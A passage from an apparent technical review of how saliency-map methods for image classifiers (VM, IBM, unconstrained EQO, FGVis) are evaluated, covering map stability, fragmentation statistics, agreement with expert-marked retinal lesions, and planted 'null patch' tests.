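A map that changes whenever the search uses different background colours would be a poor explanation, even if each version passed the tests above. Zhang and McMillan compared three colour sequences on 100 photographs and found that the top-ranked fifth of pixels overlapped by 0.842 for IBM and 0.913 for VM. Unconstrained EQO had only one map per photograph, so we don't know whether the filter improved stability or the search was already stable.

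They did measure how scattered all three kinds of map were. For each map, they calculated the share of top-ranked pixels that belonged to the largest connected patch of such pixels. They called the map fragmented if that share was below a quarter.

| Search | Average share in the largest patch | Fragmented maps |
|---|---|---|
| VM | 0.757 | 0 of 300 |
| IBM | 0.612 | 23 of 300 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.024 | 100 of 100 |

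The filters produce connected maps even though they have no smoothness penalty, possibly because scattered pixels create edges that were not in the clean photograph, and the filters make the search less likely to use units that respond to those edges.

However, a connected map is not necessarily faithful, because a smoothness penalty on the mask would also raise the share, regardless of what happened in the hidden layers. Filtering also does not always remove odd textures. On ResNet-50, Wagner and colleagues found a fine grid pattern in the FGVis maps, some of it outside the object. They left its cause to later research, though earlier researchers had suspected the skip connections.

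### Experts and planted evidence

All these tests compare a map with the network itself. Wagner and colleagues came closest to checking maps against outside evidence. They trained a network to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, used FGVis to find the pixels behind its decisions, and compared those pixels with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 photographs.

Counting a lesion type as found if the regions overlapped by at least half, FGVis detected haemorrhages in 90.5 per cent of the photographs that contained them, and small red dots in 86.0 per cent. An earlier method based on class activation maps, which are coarser, had detected 97.2 per cent of the haemorrhages but only 50 per cent of the red dots. FGVis was also somewhat behind on the other two types of lesion. Its advantage was with evidence only a few pixels wide. (With a looser requirement of 25 per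 cent overlap, which Wagner and colleagues preferred because the experts' outlines were coarse, it was ahead on all four.)

This is useful for medicine but provides little evidence about activation preservation, because there was no run without the gradient filter. The fine resolution alone could explain the result for red dots. The figures also count only lesions found, not how often FGVis highlighted healthy tissue. Experts mark what a doctor would look for, which may differ from what the network used.

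Planting the evidence avoids that last problem. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, describe a way to do this with an ordinary trained classifier. They start from an image of random noise and optimise two small patches. Patch $a$ raises the score of one category, say "goldfish". The other is a null patch, which raises the score of "teapot" but leaves the goldfish score unchanged, both when patch $a$ is present and when it is absent:

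$$f_{\text{goldfish}}(\text{noise} + a + \text{null}) = f_{\text{goldfish}}(\text{noise} + a), \qquad f_{\text{goldfish}}(\text{noise} + \text{null}) = f_{\text{goldfish}}(\text{noise}).$$

Under these conditions, which the optimisation meets only approximately, a map for "goldfish" should give the null patch no credit. If the map's values add up to 40 and those in the null patch add up to 10, the map's error on this test is 0.25.

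Khakzar and colleagues apply their tests to extremal perturbations, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and several other methods, but not to FGVis or ClipGrad. Zhang and McMillan report no test with planted features and no study of whether their maps help people understand a model better. The closest result for representation matching is on graphs, where Zhao and colleagues trained a network to use a shortcut and the aligned explainer identified it.

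The null patch would be an especially demanding test for VM. It activates many hidden units on the clean image because the network responds to it as it would to a teapot. VM discourages lowering the activation of any of these units, whether or not the unit matters to "goldfish". It might therefore keep part of the null patch only because removing it changes the activations. IBM does not protect active units in this way, so comparing the two would show how much irrelevant content VM preserves.

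Two other designs from Khakzar and colleagues would help. In the first, each of two patches raises the score of its own category without affecting the other's, so the map should move from one patch to the other when the requested category changes. This would test whether VM partly copies the photograph regardless of category. In the second, either of two patches is enough for the same category, so removing one leaves the score unchanged, and a method should credit both equally. Running Unconstrained EQO on such an image would show how much of its poor deletion score could come from redundant evidence, without any rerouting.

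A network may process optimised patches on noise through channels that photographs seldom use, so success on these images would not guarantee success on photographs. But the correct answer would be known in advance, which is not true of any photograph used to test ClipGrad so far.
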